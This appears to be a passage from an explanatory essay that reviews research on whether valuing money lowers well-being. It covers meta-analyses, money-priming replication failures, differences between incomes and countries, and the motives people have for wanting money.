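*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Side of the American Dream* (Bradshaw, Conigrave and colleagues, 2022) found that valuing wealth, fame and image was linked to lower well-being when people put these goals above others. It combined 105 studies of 70,110 people, which used a questionnaire about these three goals and about personal growth, relationships, community and health. People who rated wealth, fame and image highly had very slightly higher well-being, with a correlation of 0.07. For wealth alone the correlation was 0.03, which could easily be zero. The correlation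 between well-being and how far people put the three goals above the others was −0.22, but this figure comes from only 14 studies and 2,216 people.

Someone like Paul may be unhappy because he cares so little about his friends, and his interest in money may have nothing to do with it. A rough calculation shows that this could explain most of the result. Simple ratings of growth, relationships, community and health had a correlation of 0.26 with well-being. If both sets of ratings vary by the same amount and have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the gap between them should have a correlation with well-being of

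(0.07 − 0.26) / √(2 − 2 × 0.5) = −0.19.

This is close to −0.22, even though the calculation starts from a slightly positive link between well-being and wanting wealth, fame and image. The 0.5 is an assumption, but a somewhat lower figure gives a similar answer.

Similarly, the translator's extra spending does her some good, and all of her loss comes from the free time she gave up for it.

### How it might make people unhappy

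Psychologists have proposed several ways putting money first could lower well-being. The simplest is that it leaves less time for other people. Self-determination theory, the tradition Kasser and Ryan work in, holds that everyone needs to feel close to others, capable, and free to make their own choices. Someone who spends her evenings earning money may meet these needs less often.

Dittmar and colleagues tested this using studies that had measured the needs as well as materialism and well-being. In 23 samples, materialism correlated at −0.18 with feeling close to others. The link between closeness and well-being was 0.42 after adjustment for materialism. Multiplying the two gives about −0.08, roughly two thirds of the total link of −0.12 between materialism and well-being in those samples. *Materialism and Subjective Well-Being Among Chinese Higher Vocational College Students* (2026) also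 found that unmet needs accounted for part of the link. But most of these studies measured people only once, and loneliness may lead people to turn to money.

Materialistic people tend to have worse relationships. *Breaking the Loop*, a meta-analysis of 72 studies and 44,376 people, found a correlation of −0.18 between materialism and social well-being, which includes loneliness and satisfaction with relationships. Long working hours may not be the only reason. In *Unpacking the effects of materialism on interpersonal relationships*, Moldes found that materialism raised the standards people set for those close to them, especially for achievement and image. A wife who expects her husband to be rich may be disappointed in him even if he works short hours.

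Materialism may also lower well-being through comparison, because someone who wants to be richer than other people can nearly always find somebody richer. Dittmar and colleagues describe an experiment in which materialistic women felt further from the person they wanted to be after seeing advertisements with expensive goods. If comparison lowers well-being by making people dissatisfied with their finances, materialistic people should consistently be less satisfied with theirs. But the correlations between materialism and financial satisfaction were positive in about half the studies and negative in the rest, so there is little support for this explanation.

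### Does insecurity come first?

Suppose a boy grows up in a home where the rent is always late, and at 30 he is anxious and badly wants to be rich. His upbringing may have caused both. If so, persuading him to care less about money would do little for his anxiety, and it might even hurt him if it stopped him from saving.

Dittmar and colleagues cite several studies that fit this explanation. People whose mothers were cold and controlling, whose parents divorced or whose families were short of money tend to be more materialistic. In experiments, people also cared more about money after researchers made them doubt themselves, feel insecure or think about death.

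Current poverty seems to matter less than this might suggest. Wei and Guo (2026), in *Materialism Profiles Across Levels of Subjective Family Economic Status*, surveyed 1,641 Chinese vocational students and sorted them into groups with low, moderate and high materialism. The share of students in each group was about the same whether they thought their families were badly off or well off. But students who feel equally poor may have had very different childhoods.

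*Materialism and Living Well* (Kasser, 2018) reviews studies of whether people's materialism and well-being change together over time. The studies followed one group of young Americans for 12 years, another for two years, and a group of Icelandic adults for six months. In all three groups, people tended to become less happy as they came to care relatively more about money and possessions, and happier as they came to care less. A difficult childhood can't easily explain this, because it is the same at the start of a study as at the end. But a recent event such as losing a job could, since it may make someone unhappy and more concerned with money in the same month.

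In one small experiment, American adolescents attended sessions about spending, saving and giving. Those who had been very materialistic became less so, and their self-esteem rose over the following months compared with a control group. But talking about money with adults may have helped them in ways other than making them less materialistic. About half of the families earned more than $100,000 a year, so the result may not apply to children from poor families.

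Materialism and low well-being probably each cause the other. Most studies measured both at the same time, so the evidence that materialism lowers well-being is weaker than the number of studies would suggest.

### Experiments with reminders of money

Psychologists have also tried to show the effects of money by reminding people of it, a method called priming. In 2006, Kathleen Vohs and two colleagues reported that people who had seen pictures of money or unscrambled phrases about it were less willing to help others and preferred to work alone. In one experiment, a screensaver showed either banknotes or fish, and people who had seen the banknotes placed their chairs farther from a stranger's. If a brief reminder of money can have these effects, a lifetime of thinking about it might have much larger ones.

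Later tests mostly failed to find such effects. In *Do subtle reminders of money change people's political views?*, Rohrer, Pashler and Harris (2015) repeated four experiments in which reminders of money had seemed to make people more favourable to inequality and free markets. With much larger samples, the average effect was 0.03 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. They later learned that the original researchers had run several other studies that found no effect.

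One of those original researchers then tested priming more thoroughly. *Show Me the Money* (Caruso, Shapira and Landy, 2017) reports three experiments with 4,649 people, with plans published in advance. Four of the five priming methods made people think about money, but none of the five consistently changed anything else the researchers measured, including how self-sufficient people felt and how long they persisted at a task.

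Lodder, Ong and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of money priming*, collected 246 experiments, 100 of them unpublished.

| Experiments | Average effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All | 0.31 |
| Published | 0.42 |
| Unpublished | 0.15 |
| Planned publicly in advance | 0.01 |

We would expect this if researchers mostly published the experiments that worked. The comparison isn't quite fair, because 38 of the 47 experiments planned in advance measured support for the existing social system. After a correction for missing studies, laboratory experiments in which people handled real money and researchers then watched their behaviour still showed a large effect. But the margin of error was very large, and only one experiment on behaviour of any kind had been planned publicly in advance.

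Money-priming studies should therefore carry very little weight here. The same doubt applies to experiments that show people luxury goods and then ask how they feel, which some psychologists cite as evidence that materialism causes unhappiness. Even if the effects were real, seeing a banknote on a screen doesn't change what a person wants from life.

### Differences between incomes and countries

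Dittmar and colleagues found that income made no clear difference to the harm done by putting money first, but only 26 samples had usable figures for personal income and 20 for household income. The harm might still be smaller for rich people, because they can get what they want, and for poor people, because they want money for rent and food rather than for show.

*Zeroing in on the dark side of the American Dream* (Nickerson, Schwarz and colleagues, 2003) had much better data on income. It used a survey that asked American students at about 18 how much they cared about being well off, then asked about their lives nearly 20 years later. More than 10,000 people answered. Those who had cared more about money were less satisfied with their lives, but the difference shrank as household income rose. Family life was an exception, since people who had cared more about money were less satisfied with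 it whatever they earned. This fits the model quite well, because a high income makes up for a lot but not for time lost with family. Nearly all of these people had been to selective colleges, though, and few were poor.

The link between valuing money and lower well-being also varies between countries. Dittmar and colleagues estimate that it is weaker where incomes are more unequal (−0.12 in South Africa, compared with −0.20 in Denmark) and in fast-growing economies. Surveys of thousands of Europeans found that in Scandinavia and western Europe, people who thought it important to be rich and own expensive things were less satisfied with their lives, but in southern Europe they were more satisfied.

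Valuing money may harm people's well-being less when those around them value it too. Dittmar and colleagues estimated that the correlation between valuing money and well-being was −0.12 in samples made up entirely of people in fields such as business and economics, compared with −0.19 in samples with no one from those fields.

Bradshaw and colleagues describe the harm of putting wealth, fame and image first as universal, but their evidence doesn't establish that. Thirteen of the 14 studies behind the claim included North Americans, and none came from Africa, South America or western Europe. In the only low-income sample, the correlation was −0.05, which could be zero.

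### What people want the money for

Two people can rate money equally important for different reasons. One wants to pay for her children's education, and the other wants his old classmates to envy him. In *Money and subjective well-being*, Srivastava, Locke and Bartol (2001) suspected that earlier research had blamed money for the effects of motives such as wanting to be envied.

Researchers used answers from 240 business students to develop questions about why people want money, tested the questions on another 492, and then surveyed 266 more. As in other studies, students who thought money more important had lower well-being. But the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for a few motives, such as showing off, seeking power and overcoming self-doubt. Students with these motives cared more about money and were less happy. Wanting money for security or to support a family wasn't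 linked to lower well-being in the same way.

*College students' motivations for money and subjective well-being* (2007) reports a similar pattern among 157 students. Their overall desire to make money was unrelated to their well-being, but students who wanted money to help others, to feel secure or to feel proud of themselves tended to be happier. Gardarsdóttir, Dittmar and Aspinall (2009), in *It's not the money, it's the quest for a happier self*, found that people who wanted money in order to become happier tended to be less happy, perhaps because people who are already happy have less need to seek happiness in a bigger salary.

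These are small surveys, mostly of students, and they can't show that a change of motive would make anyone happier. But they weaken the case that materialistic people are unhappy because they love money for itself. People who want money to show off, overcome self-doubt or become happier want it as a means. They may be unhappy because money doesn't get them those things. A man who doubts his own worth can double his salary and still doubt it, and if he then concludes that he needs to double it again, he will work as long as someone who wants money for its own sake.
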